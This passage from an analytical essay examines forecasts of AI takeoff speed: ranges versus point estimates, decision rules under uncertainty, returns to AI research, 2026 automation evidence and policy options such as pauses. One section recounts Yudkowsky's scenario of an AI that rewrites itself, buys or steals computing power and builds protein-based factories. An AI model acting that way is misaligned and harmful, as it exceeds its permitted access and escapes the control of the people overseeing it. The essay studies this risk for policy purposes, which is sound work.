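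In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson asks whether to trust the model over standard extrapolations, which predict annual growth of about 3 per cent or less. He restates the model's forecast as a 50 per cent chance that annual growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2043. This wording is better because 30 per cent growth is finite and people can check whether it has happened. A forecast of when output will pass a stated level is similarly useful. As with Solomonoff's computers, the exact level hardly affects the date near the end of the curve.

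### Single numbers, ranges and scenarios

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised *incredible certitude*, reporting exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lists six practices that lead to it. One is "wishful extrapolation", extending a result by using untenable assumptions. Another is "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that follow from different assumptions. Forecasts that the economy will become infinite in 2047 and that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent would be dueling certitudes if their supporters stated them without qualification.

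Forecasters often use Occam's razor to choose between such models, preferring the simpler one. Roodman appeals to it when he argues against assuming a complete break with the past. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, or that choosing them leads to better decisions. Simplicity would not settle this dispute anyway, because a single equation for 12,000 years and a constant growth rate since 1820 are each simple in a different way.

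His alternative is to start with assumptions weak enough to be credible, see what they imply, and only then add stronger ones. The result is usually a range. In the example with four exponents, suppose a forecaster can defend only the claims that r is between 0.8 and 1.4 and that the ceiling is at most a million. The forecast should then be that A will be between 10.5 and a million at year 3. If there is also good evidence that r is at most 1.2, the upper end falls to 97.7, and readers can see how much that one assumption narrows the range.

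Many clients would rather have a single number. Manski (2018) recalls in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that a fellow economist told him clients need one and cannot be given a range. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office said this figure was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high estimate, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and keep a single figure for the accounts if the law requires one.

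The best format depends on how much the forecaster knows. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a scale from full probability distributions, where the evidence supports them, to percentile bounds and then to rougher estimates. The table applies four formats to A at year 3.

| Format | Forecast | What the forecaster must defend |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,532 or 250,032 | The probabilities and the exact ceiling |
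| Quantiles | A 75 per cent chance of less than 100, and a 25 per cent chance that A has reached its ceiling | The probabilities, and a ceiling of at least 100 |
| Bounds | Between 10.5 and a million | The range of exponents and a maximum ceiling |
| Scenarios | Four described futures, from slow growth to a rapid rise that stops at a ceiling | That each future is possible |

Scenarios require the least knowledge, but they can mislead readers who assume that all of them are equally likely. Quantiles are the most informative of the formats that don't need an exact ceiling. They can still be badly wrong if the equation used to produce them is wrong, so a forecaster should also report the results from another plausible equation.

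### When a wide range is enough for a decision

Even a range as wide as 10 to a million can be useful, because people rarely need to know the exact value of A. They need to know which action to take, and that often depends only on whether A passes some threshold.

Suppose a planner will lose 100 if A passes 1,000 by the end of year 3, and can buy a safeguard that prevents the loss. With the four equally likely exponents, the chance of passing 1,000 is 25 per cent, whether the ceiling is 10,000 or a million. The expected loss without the safeguard is therefore 25, so a planner who minimises expected cost will buy the safeguard at any price below 25.

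Other rules do not use probabilities. Under *maximin*, a planner chooses the action with the least bad worst case. Under *minimax regret*, the planner chooses the action whose outcome could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. If the safeguard costs 40, a planner who buys it unnecessarily has a regret of 40, and one who needed it but didn't buy it has a regret of 60.

| Price of the safeguard | Lowest expected loss | Maximin | Minimax regret |
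|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 40 | Do not buy | Buy | Buy |
| 60 | Do not buy | Buy | Do not buy |

At a price of 10 the rules agree, so the planner can decide despite the wide range. At higher prices they disagree because they reflect different attitudes to risk, and a better estimate of the ceiling would not resolve this. But the form of the model could matter. Giving equal weight to a model in which growth comes in yearly steps halves the chance of passing 1,000 to 12.5 per cent, and a planner who goes by averages would no longer buy at a price of 20.

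Some officials want a plain verdict of safe or unsafe. Under the European Food Safety Authority's approach, described in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once officials define that level, scientists can give an unqualified answer. For example, if "safe" means at least a 90 per cent chance that A stays below 1,000, the four-exponent forecast gives a clear verdict of unsafe.

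Robust decision-making is a way to choose a plan when people cannot agree on the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) applies the term "deep uncertainty" to cases where those involved do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND uses the method for water supply, energy and coastal protection. Analysts run models of a proposed plan many times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. They then look for a plan that performs acceptably under most of those assumptions, often one that changes when a chosen warning sign appears.

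In the example, the planner could wait until year 2 and buy the safeguard only if A has passed 30. By then the fastest case is at 55.9 and the next fastest at 12.9, so they are easy to tell apart. If the safeguard costs 40, this plan costs 10 on average, compared with 40 for buying at once and 25 for never buying.

But the plan works only if the planner can install the safeguard quickly, because the fastest case passes 1,000 about four months after year 2. If installation takes a year, the planner must decide by about year 1.3, when the two fastest cases are at 6.8 and 4.8. A 20 per cent measurement error could hide the difference between them, so waiting for a warning sign is least reliable when growth is fastest.

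The list of futures may also be incomplete. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, warn against both "incredible certitude", which assumes things that are wrong, and "nihilism", which ignores credible information. For outcomes that nobody has foreseen, they propose bounding how good or bad the result could be instead of guessing their probabilities. The planner might be unable to describe what could go wrong outside the four cases, but could still argue that the loss would not exceed some stated amount.

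A wide range is sometimes too uncertain to settle a decision. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that data don't determine whether to adopt a policy when its possible effects on welfare include both positive and negative values. A net benefit between 1 and a million is enough to justify a policy, but the much narrower range between −1 and 1 is not.

When harm grows with A, the right choice can depend on the ceiling. Suppose that the harm at year 3 equals A, and that a safeguard costing 10,000 would prevent all of it. The expected harm is 2,532 with a ceiling of 10,000 and 250,032 with a ceiling of a million, so a planner who goes by averages should buy the safeguard only in the second case. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes a method called threshold analysis, which finds the input value at which the decision changes.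 Here that value is a ceiling of about 40,000, so the planner only needs to know whether the ceiling is above or below that level.

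## What the distinction means for the speed of an AI takeoff

A planner who waits for a warning sign needs time to act once it appears, and with AI that time depends on the speed of takeoff. Neither the claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do nor the claim that nothing can grow to infinity is about speed, though people often infer the speed from one or the other.

### Slow and fast takeoff

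Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test of takeoff speed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a takeoff that is slow by this test would bring much faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

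The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose AI goes from human ability to far beyond it in 18 months, but businesses take five more years to make use of it, and world output then suddenly doubles within a year. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate, while Christiano would call it fast.

Neither definition depends on whether growth has a limit. If world output doubles in eight years and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, output becomes infinite after 16 years. By Christiano's test this takeoff is slow, because a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, describes Christiano's forecast as a slow takeoff that ends in this kind of growth. If output instead stayed on its present trend, rose tenfold in six months and then never grew again, the takeoff would be fast and bounded.

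The term "intelligence explosion" is similarly ambiguous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Proving that capabilities cannot go to infinity in finite time would not rule out such an acceleration.

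### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to AISafety.info, both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky expected it to be sudden and to come from one AI system improving itself, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and to involve the whole economy.

Yudkowsky later described both scenarios in his paper on returns. In his own scenario, the first AI to get lasting returns from self-improvement rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories. It then works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within days, and uses them to build tiny factories.

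In the other scenario, which he attributed to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation, the first AI systems are expensive and do only a little of the world's mental work, so no single system matters much compared with billions of people. As AI gets cheaper, it does more of the work, and the economy's growth rate rises smoothly until output doubles somewhere between once a month and once a year. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth in this scenario is gradual only at the start.

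Both men were making predictions, and neither argued that progress is unbounded. They disagreed about how large the returns to self-improvement would be and whether one project could keep them to itself.

They also disagreed about how to forecast. Hanson relied on the pattern of past growth, while Yudkowsky wanted to reason from the mechanism, as Fermi did with the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did. Extrapolating from the earlier pulls would have given the wrong answer. But Fermi understood neutrons, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands the returns to AI research nearly as well. He thinks we may be able to find out whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but probably not when.

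Yudkowsky has since changed his view of what could cause a sudden takeoff. AISafety.info reports that he now thinks ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce leaps large enough to cause one before AI starts to improve itself.

### "We cannot predict it, so it will be fast"

The claim that takeoff will be fast is itself a prediction. If we knew nothing about what follows human-level AI, we would have no more reason to expect a takeoff of days than one of decades.

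A fast takeoff would be hard to forecast, because faster change shortens the prediction horizon in calendar time. This may be why it seems natural to infer that a takeoff that is hard to forecast would be fast. But slow processes can be hard to forecast too. Languages change slowly, yet nobody can predict how English will sound in five hundred years.

Uncertainty about the returns to AI research should make a forecaster give more weight to both a very fast takeoff and the possibility that self-improvement stalls. But if there is even a 10 per cent chance of a takeoff too fast to respond to, preparing now may be worthwhile, even for someone who thinks a slow takeoff is much more likely.

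### "Infinity is impossible, so it will be gradual"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that progress will be manageable from the fact that no physical quantity will follow a growth equation to infinity. Ord gives a simple counterexample. Let A(t) be the level that AI would reach at time t if people did all the research. If AI makes research ten times as fast and has no further effect, the level becomes A(10t). The curve keeps its shape and any ceiling stays where it was, but each year brings a decade of progress.

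For example, suppose that without AI's help, ability would double every year and reach a ceiling of a million times its present level in about 20 years. If AI made progress ten times faster, ability would double every five weeks, grow a thousandfold in a year and reach the ceiling in two years. In both cases growth is exponential at a constant rate, without feedback, and ability stays finite.

Ord thinks even this much speed would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. AI abilities would probably advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and the public's ability to respond. Each new system would be a bigger advance over the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

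The leading developer's advantage would also grow. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. If the leader's research sped up tenfold and its rivals' did not, a four-month lead would soon amount to more than three years of progress at the old pace.

Ord's example shows that the danger does not depend on the shape of the curve, but it is hypothetical and gives no reason to think research will become ten times as fast. Several groups have tried to answer the empirical question of whether such a speed is likely.

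### Estimating the returns to AI research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They and later researchers ask whether better software could sustain an acceleration without more computers.

The *returns to research* measure how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the returns are 1.2, one doubling of effort makes AI 2.3 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.3 times as many artificial researchers. That is more than the next doubling of effort requires, so progress speeds up. If the returns are 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7 times and progress slows down.

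In Jones's equation, this number is λ/β, which researchers usually call r. It differs from the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, but both are above 1 when λ is larger than β. Based on the rough figures given earlier for other fields, λ/β is about 5 for computer chips and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the American economy.

Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The latest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also includes earlier estimates, such as those by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for several fields of AI.

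| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Pace of progress in several domains | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

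Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The data are therefore consistent with either a lasting acceleration or no lasting acceleration.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up under Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across three fields. With these values, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

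By the time progress is ten times as fast as today, software quality has doubled about 8.5 times, to about 360 times its starting level. At today's pace, that would take a little over three years. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve at least a millionfold after full automation, so on their figures the tenfold speed-up would come well before any ceiling. If the doublings kept getting shorter in the same way, quality would become infinite after 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues reject the prediction of infinite quality because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can work only so fast. Rejecting that prediction does not rule out the tenfold speed-up, which is finite.

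One weakness of the calculation is its λ of 1.40, because λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues suggest that such estimates may be too high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains from bigger computers. If λ is 1 and the ratio λ/β stays the same, reaching tenfold speed takes about 23 months instead of 17. If the ratio itself is too high, the acceleration may not happen.

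Other errors could push the ratio the other way. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later improvements, such as further training and better software for using tools.

### Bottlenecks and wider feedback loops

A larger artificial workforce may not be enough to produce an explosion in AI progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems. But researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can take three months or more, which might also limit the pace.

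Some tasks may resist automation. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work AI gets out of each computer on those tasks.

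An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of computers has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's test tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The returns to capability come out at 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency and a threshold of 1. But METR chose the tasks to test AI, and their lengths may not match those of real research work.

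He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

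Feedback can also run through hardware and the economy. In 2026, Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek developed a general theory of networks of feedback loops. Its main result is that several loops can sustain an acceleration together even if none could alone. Cunningham and colleagues build on this theory.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7 per cent and hardware progress by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. Neither field can sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each then progresses 1.1 per cent faster, so growth in both speeds up. Chan and colleagues report that the theory allows an explosion even when some tasks are hard to automate, provided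 that automation advances quickly enough in both fields. The hardware loop would be slower, since factories take years to build.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The estimates of returns mostly describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for what they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or computers.

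They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose that one extra point on the index raises research effort by a fraction x. They take the returns to research to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Efficiency therefore eventually rises by x as well. From the relation between computing power and scores, they estimate that this adds 6.5x points to the index. The loop sustains itself if the original point leads to more than one further point:

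6.5x > 1, or x > 0.15

Each point must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

Cunningham and colleagues take the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit of AI was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high.

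They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and changing one input can reverse the result. The estimates they list for growth in software efficiency range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of large models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process. With the same growth in research inputs, the threshold is 18 per cent per point using the low estimate and 7 per cent using the high one, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed.

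The average also does not show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be 19 per cent a point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also say the threshold is near but not yet crossed. They cite the same work, so this is not independent confirmation.

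An acceleration might be limited to work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. In that case, AI research could speed up sharply while the economy hardly changed.

### What finite measurements can show

Even perfect measurements of today's returns would not show whether growth will explode, because that also depends on returns at levels of ability AI has not reached. Ord treats returns above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against it, but regards neither as conclusive.

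Suppose that ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year, with a growth exponent of 0.8. It takes about 15 years to rise a thousandfold, and by then the growth rate has fallen steadily to 25 per cent. If the exponent now rises to 1.3, perhaps because AI takes over the last human tasks, ability becomes infinite in the model about 13 years later. Now suppose the exponent starts at 1.2 instead. Ability rises a thousandfold in less than four years, and the growth rate increases throughout. But if the exponent then falls to 0.8, ability never becomes infinite.

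Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a reversal could happen. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process of training new models. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI reduces one step's use to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. In what they call a growth spurt, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls when the other step uses most of the computing power.

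Ord therefore recommends looking at other evidence too, such as whether returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink. Changing the scale can also straighten a curve, so anyone who claims AI progress is accelerating needs to say on which scale.

This limitation applies most strongly to predictions of infinity. The 17-month calculation requires returns to stay high only until software has improved 360-fold. That is still an extrapolation, but researchers could check it step by step without knowing what happens beyond that point.

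### Evidence from 2026

AI now does a large share of the work inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

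The pace of AI progress has not changed as visibly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. If AI has taken over so much of the research, why has the score not begun to rise faster?

If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly to make research ten times as fast. A speed-up that built steadily to 1.35 times over six months would add just over one point to a seven-point gain, less than the usual scatter of scores around the line. A straight line up to August is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration that had only just begun.

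The automation figures are limited evidence because they come from the companies themselves and because automating a task does not necessarily make research faster. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean proportionally better AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems that do well on tests sometimes fail to raise productivity at work. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

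AI also seems to be improving at the judgement research requires. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 an Anthropic model made better decisions than human researchers about how to proceed with AI research in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. If people mainly contribute judgement, this improvement matters more than the amount of code produced.

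### Forecasts of arrival and of speed

Forecasts about AI research are easy to misread because some are about when AI will be able to do something and others are about how fast progress will be after that. In May 2026, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues write that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will by mid-2028 automate research projects that take people months. In the revised model behind *AI 2027*, the median date for a superhuman coder was November 2029.

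All of these are forecasts of arrival. An AI could build its successor and still take as long over it as people do now.

In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. These forecasts do not contradict Clark's, which is about a different event, and they predate most of the automation reported in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert has been underestimating benchmark progress, which is a reason to doubt that such panels overestimate progress, but benchmark scores can rise quickly without AI research speeding up.

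### What follows for policy

Better data would most help people who think the speed depends on measurable feedback. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and later training on tasks with checkable answers. A floor on generation time would rule out a literal infinity, while falling generation times would give some warning that progress was about to speed up. Tadepalli would prioritize measuring efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

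This information could be valuable on either side of the dispute. If generation times stayed long and efficiency grew slowly, governments would have less reason to interrupt research. But reports help only if someone can act on them quickly. If progress became ten times as fast, the two years it took to pass a law would bring as much progress as 20 years did at the old pace.

People who expect a fast takeoff, even a bounded one, have reason to want ways to slow it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, or making further development conditional on adequate safety measures. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research in data centres, and tools to verify that companies and countries keep to an agreement. Ord lists similar options, including enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

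Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to limit the pace of AI progress could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours, and that slower progress would delay benefits such as new medicines. The case for limits is therefore stronger if feedback is close to sustaining itself than if progress is about to slow on its own, and it does not depend on whether AI could ever improve without bound.

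Those who think the speed of takeoff is too uncertain to predict can prepare for a range of speeds. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, legal safeguards on how governments use AI, and better defences against biological attack. Many of these take years to set up. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Factories and stockpiles built in advance would help in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. They would do little if people lost control of the AI systems, so a government that cannot predict the speed of takeoff also has a reason to prepare a way to slow it.
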